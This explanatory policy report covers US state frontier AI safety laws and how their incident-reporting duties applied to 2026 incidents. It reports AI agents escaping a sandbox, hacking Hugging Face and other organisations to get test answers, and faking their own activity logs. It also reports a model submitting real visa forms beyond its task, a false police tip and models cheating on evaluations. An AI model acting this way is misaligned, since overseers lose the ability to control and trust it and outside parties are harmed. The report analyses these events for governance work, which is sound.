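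## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 to 2026

Most developers that answer to the EU's AI Office are American, and since 1 January 2026 the largest have also had safety duties under California law. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

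### A promise the state can enforce

All three laws require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The state can seek a fine if a developer breaks its rules, a penalty that companies did not face under the safety promises they made in Seoul in 2024. None of the three laws sets a test that a model must pass or lets officials block a release.

Suppose a developer promises to try 300 jailbreaks for biological weapons on each new model, and to release it only if fewer than 1% succeed. If four succeed and the developer releases the model anyway, it has broken its promise and the state can sue. If two succeed, the measured rate is 0.67% and the developer has kept its promise, although the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence.

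A company that promises only "appropriate testing" could release a model with weak defenses against attack, and the state would struggle to prove a breach. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the numbers. Publication gives companies some reason to keep them, because journalists and customers can compare the documents.

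### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train a leading model without being subject to most of these duties.

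The Act is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
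- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most adversarial attacks do damage far below the threshold, but a prompt injection could reach it by making a powerful agent shut down a large hospital chain's computers. A careful developer would consider such attacks when assessing catastrophic risk, but the Act doesn't mention them.

### What a large developer must publish

The company sets out its safety rules in a "frontier AI framework", which must describe how it approaches ten subjects. These subjects include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

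The Act lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reads the state laws a little more strictly in its July 2026 comparison. It argues that large developers must carry out risk assessments because they have to publish the results. That seems right, but the company still defines in its framework what an assessment consists of.

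A company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment, and arguably release a model under the weaker commitment before the public learns of the change.

A frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may include this information in the system card, the document about testing and safeguards that most large developers already publish with a new model.

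A developer could report in its summary that no jailbreak succeeded but omit how many its testers tried or whether they adapted them to the model, which readers would need to know to judge the test. It may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, though it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

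A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential, but they give a public authority some information about unreleased models, which the EU AI Act may not cover.

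### Incidents and whistleblowers

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury;
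- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers near misses. That limit mattered in the break-ins of 2026. A developer doesn't have to report the theft of its most capable model's weights unless somebody is hurt. SB 1047 would not have made injury a condition for reporting, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't either.

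The report can be brief, giving the date, a short description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Act doesn't require the root-cause analysis that signatories of the EU Code must provide. Members of the public can't obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), but officials may pass them to the legislature and the governor.

Employees may be the state's best source of information about what a company does not disclose. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal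 reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief directors every quarter. If an employee who sues shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Late changes to the bill excluded most people who work for AI companies from this protection, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This criticism is partly right, but METR points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

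### The size of the fines

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited statement, or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but this penalty doesn't apply to them.

A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, far below the EU's limit of 3%. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one careless release, but only hundreds of violations would approach the EU maximum. Large developers probably worry more about the lawsuit itself, which could expose internal documents and alarm customers.

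### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form closer to SB 1047 than the final law. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the text with one modelled on SB 53 and dropped the ban.

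The amended law still goes further than SB 53 in several ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, which should make it harder to promise only "appropriate testing". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The definition of an incident is the same as California's, so New York will learn sooner about the same narrow set of events.

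New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to administer the law. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. The office can write rules and may require companies to report or publish more than the Act lists, such as information after an incident. It could, for example, require them to disclose how many attempts a reported success rate is based on. The Act doesn't clearly let the office set a maximum rate. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

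### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. It was also the first to require independent annual audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

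The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the bill, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

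METR calls this a procedural audit because the law doesn't direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. In the case of the 300 jailbreaks, the auditor would check whether the company made all 300 attempts and applied its 1% limit. She wouldn't have to ask whether 300 attempts were enough, or whether a skilled attacker would have succeeded on the 301st. The audit is still useful because a company could otherwise claim to have run tests that it skipped.

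Some developers have proposed a more demanding kind of review. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of another bill, describes a framework that Anthropic released in June 2026. Under it, an independent evaluator would examine a company's most capable models and publish any disagreement with the company's own risk estimate.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
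|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Framework | Describes the company's approach | Describes it "in detail" | Describes the company's approach |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, of procedure |
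| Statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law doesn't let private individuals sue over violations either. Someone injured by a model would have to rely on ordinary liability law, though they could try to use a developer's violation of its own framework as evidence of negligence.

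### Connecticut and California's voluntary assessments

Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower part of the design. Its legislature passed SB 5, a bill on online safety and AI, on 1 May 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it later that month (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2026). The provisions on frontier developers took effect on 1 October and use the same thresholds as the California and New York laws (Morrison Foerster, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*, 2026).

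Connecticut requires large developers to set up an internal process for employees' concerns by 1 January 2027, according to LexBlog. Employees must be able to report anonymously, and the company must investigate, act immediately to eliminate dangers and inform its officers and directors every quarter (Holland & Knight, 2026). The law imposes no public disclosure duties on frontier developers, as Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* points out. A company's directors might therefore learn about a serious jailbreak without the state being told.

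In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that several bills had proposed independent audits but that California hadn't yet enacted any such requirement. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which had passed by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a system of "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models. The system is voluntary for developers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

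A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive). The two laws could eventually improve the quality of audits, which Illinois will need when its own audit requirement starts. They could also provide a standard for judging models, which SB 53 lacks. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write "advanced safety standards" covering robustness and foreseeable misuse, but missing a standard would not by itself have made a company liable.

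### Evidence on compliance

Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has published its framework and transparency reports. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law required it, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Separating the two lets a company experiment with ambitious commitments without risking a fine, but readers have to work out which promises the state can enforce.

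Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model in case it acted against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

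OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. The company acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute was over what OpenAI had promised, in wording the company had written itself. If a court resolved every ambiguity in the developer's favour, a developer could use its own unclear drafting as a defence. New York's requirement for detail could reduce this problem, and an Illinois auditor would have to decide what the unclear wording meant.

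The evidence California collects is mostly confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on reports from employees, but both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. A report of zero incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen or that companies did not report it, and readers would have little way to tell which. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can change them.

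### Whether SB 53 is a good model

Supporters value the law's restraint. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies room to experiment, while rigid technical rules or approval before release would not. Attacks on AI models do change quickly, and a fixed list of jailbreaks written into law in 2025 would have been out of date within months. But a law could avoid that problem by requiring tests that adapt to the model, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does.

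Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53's yearly reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop, and argues that the Act turns the debate over catastrophic risk into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The second claim goes too far, because the Act penalises a developer that breaks its own framework but sets no separate penalty for one that follows a careless framework.

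The most detailed assessment is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that a large group of researchers published through the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that might prove wrong. But Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to go further by strengthening its capacity for outside evaluation, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. The group isn't entirely detached from its subject, since one of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the earlier California report on which SB 53 drew and has since joined Anthropic.

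The Carnegie report says SB 53 gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law provides no systematic way to do this. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports the critics, because officials review what companies send them but have no right under SB 53 to inspect a model, repeat a test or order an audit.

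That matters more for a federal law than for a state one. One state's weak law doesn't stop other states from passing stronger ones, as Illinois did by adding audits, but a federal standard that replaced state laws would. Americans for Responsible Innovation also quotes Newsom's own assessment that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Defenders can answer that Congress could copy SB 53 and add audits later, though Congress would first have to agree to add them.

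On 4 September 2026 the sponsors of the three laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on leading AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification (Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026)). They asked for a voluntary agreement because none of their laws lets a state slow a developer down.

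## How the reporting laws fared in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time, and California officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Other incidents came to light over the following months, and SB 53 doesn't appear to have required reports of those either.

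### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had detected a serious breach, carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, summarizes what was known by then. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

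The AI agents carried out the intrusion, and no outsider had manipulated them, so this was not an adversarial attack on an AI system. SB 53's drafters had foreseen intrusions by AI systems when they defined catastrophic risk.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

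### Three categories that need a victim

SB 53 requires developers to report only a "critical safety incident". The New York and Illinois laws define the term identically.

Two of the four categories require "death or bodily injury". One covers tampering with a model's weights or stealing them, and the other covers loss of control of a model. A third covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

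The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but under SB 53 that counts as a reportable incident only if it causes injury. The harm requirement was partly a late change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, lists amendments that answered opponents' concerns, including one that narrowed "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm.

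These thresholds leave a wide gap. If an agent escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million from a bank without hurting anyone, none of the three categories would apply.

### The fourth category, element by element

An incident in the remaining category need not cause harm, but it must meet three conditions. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

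In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents' conduct counted as deception. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs, which became public a month later, make deception much easier to establish. A developer relies on logs to see what its agents are doing, so an agent that falsifies them is deceiving its developer in a fairly ordinary sense.

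The second element also looks satisfied. The agents were in an evaluation that measured their hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. The exception is useful because red-teamers often try to make a model deceive them, and without the exception developers would have to report many successful tests.

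Arnold and Llerena think the third element is the hardest to meet, because a break-in that did little damage is far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. However, the Act's test is what the incident "demonstrates". An attack on an outside company by hundreds of agents acting without instructions is evidence that the risk was higher than the developer had assumed, even if the attack did little damage, so on that reading OpenAI had to report it. The narrower reading requires the incident itself to have brought a catastrophe closer, which it probably did not.

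California's officials took the narrower view of the law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings, but the office doesn't seem to have changed its position since. It told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

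That reading of the law is reasonable, but it could easily discourage reports. The developer decides first whether an incident qualifies, and it can now cite the state's reading when it chooses not to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena also object that, under this definition, the law requires a report only if the company already knows whether a model deceived it and whether the risk has grown. A company often can't know this until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

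Even if the duty had applied, OpenAI could have met it by sending the state a short, confidential description. It disclosed more than that in its public statement of 21 July. The duty to report matters most when a company would rather not publish anything.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced his own investigation of the hack. He could find a violation of SB 53 even if the hack wasn't a critical safety incident, because the law also requires OpenAI to follow its own framework.

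Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That is plausible but not certain. The bill covered cases in which a model acted without a user's request, and it did not require deception or injury. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which is similar to the SB 53 requirement that is most in doubt here.

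### What OpenAI owed the European Union

OpenAI notified the European Commission. The EU AI Act required it to do so if the incident was a "serious incident", meaning one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the harms quoted by DLA Piper (2025). Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, but it isn't clear that this amounts to "serious harm to property". If the agents reached personal data, the breach might have infringed EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

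The Code of Practice provides a firmer basis because it sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But a company can argue that the duties don't cover unreleased models. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal one it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe at the time.

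Herbosch is probably right that OpenAI had to report the breach, but a company that had not signed the Code and was testing only unreleased models could reasonably have argued that it had no duty to report.

OpenAI's later decisions show how uncertain the threshold is. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied. OpenAI still filed an incident report about DseWiki, on a date the Commission wouldn't disclose, but it filed none about the incident involving RubyGems.

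### Three other cases under the same test

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these break-ins either. Without an injury or enormous damage, the only category left was deception, which applies when a model deceives its own developer. A model that hacks an outside organisation but leaves accurate logs for its developer doesn't qualify. In Europe, Anthropic was in much the same position as OpenAI, since it had also signed the Code.

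The second case is access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists among the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Unauthorised access to a government portal injures nobody by itself, so SB 53 would again require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown a greater risk of catastrophe.

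Even if an agent had read patients' records, the result would be the same, because none of the four categories mentions privacy. The EU's definition is broader but protects rights under EU law, which Australian patients dealing with their own government generally can't invoke. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation that the developer's model has entered its systems, although data-breach laws might.

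The third case caused the least damage and fits the state laws worst. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

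Nobody was hurt. The fourth category doesn't apply because it requires the model to have deceived its developer, and if the model misled anyone, it was the State Department, not Anthropic. The episode doesn't match any of the harms on the EU's list either. Anthropic reported it to the US government voluntarily.

The table shows how the public learned of these incidents and one other, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It leaves out the Medicare case.

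| Incident | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Noticeboard on a German wiki | May to July | Outside researchers and the press, in September |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, in July |
| Three organisations breached by Claude models | By July | Anthropic, in July |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in October |
| False tip to police | July | Anthropic, in October |

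*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reaches the same conclusion about recent incidents in general: the public learned of them through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators.

The false tip also shows a weakness in any deadline that starts with discovery. Anthropic didn't detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of about two months. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, Anthropic would still have met SB 53's 15-day deadline, because the law sets no limit on how long a company can take to discover what its models have done.

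### Near misses and internal use

GovAI wants reporting duties to include near misses, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts them as incidents. Arnold and Llerena would, at a minimum, make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no one is injured. They also suggest covering events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

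The main drawback of requiring near-miss reports is their volume. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If each attempt counted as a near miss, a large developer might have to report thousands, and officials could overlook the serious ones. Ziosi and her co-authors expect serious incidents to become more frequent, and they list how to triage incident information among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

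Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by letting companies report less urgent events at regular intervals, in anonymised and aggregated form. They also want an agency to be able to change the list of reportable events, so that it could drop a type of event once people understand it well. California would need new legislation to give an agency this power. The same 2025 paper, a study of nine safety-critical industries, considers combining compulsory reports of serious events with a voluntary channel for the rest. A voluntary channel limits the number of reports, but companies are less likely to use it the more they have to hide.

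GovAI and the Institute for Law and AI would extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models before customers do, often with fewer safeguards. If the law covers only released models, officials may learn about a dangerous ability months after the company's engineers have begun working with it.

Companies can object that such reports would expose unreleased research. If only a risk assessment triggers a duty to report, companies also have an incentive to do fewer or less thorough assessments. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, which SB 53 doesn't set. A legislature could also keep the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but end it as soon as the model affects somebody outside the company.

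### Independent investigators and preserved records

A prompt report is of limited use if the company controls what others can learn about the incident. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine the extent of the security failures, how well the safeguards had worked, or how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but told Mission Local that it hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures".

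GovAI therefore recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU doesn't require such investigations either, even though OpenAI notified the authorities there. Arnold and Llerena list questions an investigator should be able to answer, such as how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

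An investigation takes up engineers' time while they are trying to contain the damage, and it gives outsiders access to trade secrets. To reduce the burden on engineers, Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice at once and a full account after resolving the incident. Somebody must also decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate. The states often lack the expertise to judge incidents that affect national security, so Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead in those cases and independent auditors to do much of the fact-finding.

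Investigators also need evidence, so GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Better tracing would have helped in July, when five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission.

Complete logs of thousands of agents are expensive to store and may contain customers' private data. They can also be faked, as they were at OpenAI, so a duty to keep records would achieve little if agents could alter them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

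GovAI would also require developers to plan how they will fix a failure and to share the lessons with the rest of the industry, with follow-up to make sure they carry out the plan. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials may pass on from companies' internal-use assessments, since federal agencies may be better able to act on the information. They note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with non-EU countries under agreements. Wider sharing makes leaks more likely, and a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers.

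### A safe harbour for candid reports

A frank report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to keep reports short and vague. Under the EU's system, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but someone can still use the facts in it.

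GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposed that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they cooperate in good faith.

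Immunity for companies that report incidents could let a careless company escape the consequences by confessing promptly. If OpenAI's report had given it immunity, Hugging Face might have had to bear its own losses. A narrower rule could stop the report from being used as evidence in court but let the victim prove the same facts from other evidence. That would be fairer to victims but would reassure companies less, particularly if the law also required companies to preserve the evidence.

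### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

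The proposal would address the most important omission exposed by the summer's incidents, because it applies before a model is released. The word "could" seems to extend it to near misses as well. But its definition is narrow and would probably exclude the visa applications, because submitting a form on a public website bypasses no security control. In the passages of its post that Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes, OpenAI calls for monitoring but doesn't mention a duty to report the findings to the state.

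Several news reports described OpenAI's request as a reversal. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but OpenAI opposed a different bill that year, SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* adds that OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 warned about the cost of fragmented regulation without naming SB 53, and calls the new position a change of emphasis. That description is more accurate, though the change is still large. In 2024 OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, but in 2026 it asked a state to add one, and it now presents compatible state laws as a basis for a future national standard.

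### Incidents outside the largest laboratories

All these proposals concern companies that train the most powerful models. In a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that this leaves out much of the danger. Some attacks need not involve a frontier developer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that adapted its strategy to each device.

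The developer of a downloadable model usually can't see, and so can't report, what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the supply chain to the companies that build and run products with these models. They would also replace thresholds based on computing power with criteria such as how autonomously a system acts, where it is used and which tools it controls. They write that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the agents people downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments.

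The three state laws require reports only from frontier developers, so they don't cover a company that sells an email assistant built on a rented model. If a hidden instruction made the assistant send out thousands of customers' messages, the company would have to warn the European authorities within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act, provided it sold the assistant in the EU as an app, but it wouldn't have to report anything under the state laws. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents and encourages frontier developers to report those involving their smaller models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same narrow definition of a critical safety incident applies to those reports.

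A wider reporting duty would reach many small companies without compliance staff, and hobbyists who modify free models would be hard to find and fine. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards yet exist for reporting AI incidents. Without them, reports from thousands of small companies would be hard to compare. They propose making reports cheaper to file and developing common standards. Vietnam's law already covers every AI system, whatever its size or risk, and could provide some evidence on whether such a broad duty is workable.

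## Federal measures in the United States, 2025 to December 2026

No federal law requires AI developers in general to test their models against attack, fix the weaknesses they find or report incidents to the government. Federal duties exist only for particular products and customers, such as medical devices and the military. The Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements and has tried to stop states from going further. After the break-ins of summer 2026, its officials began telling companies that they must disclose incidents, though apparently no statute requires it.

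### The campaign against state laws

A federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill but dropped the moratorium, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Republican leaders later failed to get a similar clause into the annual defence bill.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump pursued the same aim without Congress by signing an executive order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put states with "onerous" laws at risk of losing some federal funding, mainly for broadband.

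The order instructs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026, eight days after California's SB 53 took effect. Its lawyers can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states, but this became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. They can also argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, but this is a weak argument against the frontier safety laws because there is little federal law for them to conflict with.

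States, including New York and Illinois, kept legislating in 2026. In late November, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, still described SB 53 as in effect.

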